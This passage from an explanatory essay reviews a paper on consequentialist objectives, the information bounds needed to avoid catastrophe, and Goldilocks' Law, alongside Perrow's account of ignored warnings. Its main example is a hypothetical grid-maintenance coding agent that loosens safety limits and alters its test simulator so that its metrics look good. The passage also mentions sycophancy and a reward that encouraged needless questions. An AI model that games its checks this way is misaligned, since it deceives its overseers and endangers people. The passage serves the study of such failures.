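A flattering chatbot can do harm only through its replies. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider what happens when a far more capable system pursues a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. They call such objectives consequentialist and contrast them with objectives that score the actions themselves, as when a model learns to imitate people.

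One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes regular tests in a simulator. Most outages happen because sensors detect a dangerous reading and shut equipment down, so the agent loosens the safety limits, and outages become rarer. The looser limits would fail the simulated tests, so the agent also changes the simulator. All the company's metrics now look good, but the grid is at serious risk of a major blackout.

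A clumsy agent would probably never get such changes accepted, so Marklund and colleagues attribute the danger to competence. They define catastrophe using two extreme cases. An agent that acts without knowing anything about the world or what people want does little good or harm. An agent that skilfully pursues an arbitrary goal could rearrange the world into something people would hate. A result is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the results of these two agents.

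To stay above the threshold, the objective must contain a minimum amount of information about what people want:

bits of information ≥ D / p

Here p is the best chance, averaged over the situations the agent might face, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. D is larger when acceptable outcomes are rarer. Dividing by p is necessary because any one good outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the designer's objective has to cover a long list of alternatives.

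This minimum depends heavily on the numbers assumed. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 on the paper's scale, the arbitrary goal gives 0.001 after allowing for its variability, and p is one in a million. D is then about 4 bits and the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Companies already train on far more data than that. Marklund and colleagues have much larger numbers in mind. They suggest a single outcome might take terabytes to describe and the list might need millions or billions of entries, but these figures are illustrations, not measurements.

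The paper's main theorem also assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. Real preferences are related, so someone who objects to an agent tampering with one simulator will object to it tampering with the next. In a second version of the theorem, the agent can generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them, and the paper argues that the minimum could stay just as large. Whether it does in practice depends on how well a reward model generalises to situations unlike any in its training data, which the theorem doesn't cover.

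Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. The agent maximises λ × (expected score) − (distance from harmless starting behaviour), where a smaller λ holds it closer to the start. Some objective and some value of λ will give a better result than the harmless starting point, however little information the designer can supply. The theorem requires only that some of the harmless behaviours are sometimes better than others, but it doesn't specify which objective or λ to choose. In the candour example, the right place to stop is the even split, where approval is still rising.

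Limiting an agent this way also makes it less useful, so Marklund and colleagues suggest learning people's preferences continually. The designer could comment while watching the agent work, and the agent could ask about outcomes it was unsure of or infer what people want from its surroundings. This approach is sensible, but they have not proved that it prevents catastrophe. They also leave open whether their result applies to models whose weights stay fixed after release, since those models are no longer explicitly optimizing a score.

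A model can be retrained often without continually learning what users prefer. Cursor updated Composer every few hours, but the reward kept encouraging needless questions until someone changed it. Updating the model more often would only have made the problem grow sooner.

### Unforeseen or ignored?

Many failures that look unforeseeable afterwards had been foreseen by someone. On this view, failures happen mainly because people ignore warnings and have little incentive to act on them, and theories about complexity or missing qualities give companies an excuse. Perrow himself observed that owners like to call an accident unique because nobody is liable for a freak event.

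In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), Perrow reserved the term "normal accident" for cases where everyone tries very hard to be safe and the system fails anyway. He excluded Bhopal, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which he blamed on management. Fukushima's operator admitted that it knew of warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis and chose to ignore them. Perrow gave a similar explanation for the 2008 financial crisis, saying that firms didn't listen to warnings because they were making too much money.

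There were warnings before the accident at Three Mile Island. In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at a similar plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling because they misunderstood what was happening. The plant was running at low power and escaped damage. An engineer at the company that built both reactors wrote a memo in which he urged it to alert its other customers, but the memo passed between offices for months without result. The operators at Three Mile Island then made the same mistake. A light on their control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, and the valve was still open. Similarly, the airline customer's flights were still booked after the assistant's reassuring message.

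Perrow answered that warnings are much easier to recognise afterwards. American nuclear plants were sending their regulator about 2,000 incident reports a year, and the manager who did not act on the memo had other safety matters that looked more urgent. The same difficulty arises with a chatbot. Suppose one new version in 20 has a serious fault, and expert testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty versions and 20% of the sound ones. Only about 17% of the versions that made them uneasy would be faulty. If a company cancelled a release every time its testers felt uneasy, most of the versions it cancelled would be sound.

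But a company can take a warning seriously without cancelling anything, by spending a few days finding out what is bothering the testers. OpenAI already knew that sycophancy was a risk when it overruled its testers in April 2025, so the failure was foreseeable. The users' enthusiasm gave the company a commercial reason not to look harder. The designers of the hospital algorithm could also have asked, before any hospital used it, whether cost was a fair proxy for need.

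The goodbyes from Meta's chatbot are a better example of a surprise, but the researchers could have checked when people give hearts before training on them. They could then have foreseen that the reward would favour something other than good answers, even if they couldn't have guessed what the chatbot would do.

Dulac and colleagues make this argument about engineering in general. They consider Perrow too pessimistic because engineers can rule out whole classes of accident without predicting each one. A ship can also carry lifeboats without its designers knowing every way it might sink. They recommend removing hazards and simplifying designs before adding more safeguards. Twitter took this approach when it stopped using a model to crop photos. Marklund and colleagues are less optimistic about very capable agents. They agree that a designer can usually correct a fault after finding it, but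 argue that there are too many possible faults to rule out in advance.

Dulac and colleagues have the stronger argument for the chatbots and coding tools of 2025, since most of the known faults in these systems belong to a few recognisable classes, such as flattery, concealed failure and rewards for avoiding work. The simulated chatbot that targeted users by favourite colour is a harder case. A developer could still count harmful replies across all users without knowing what triggered them, and that count would serve as a fallback if the classifier used to identify those replies could recognise the harm.
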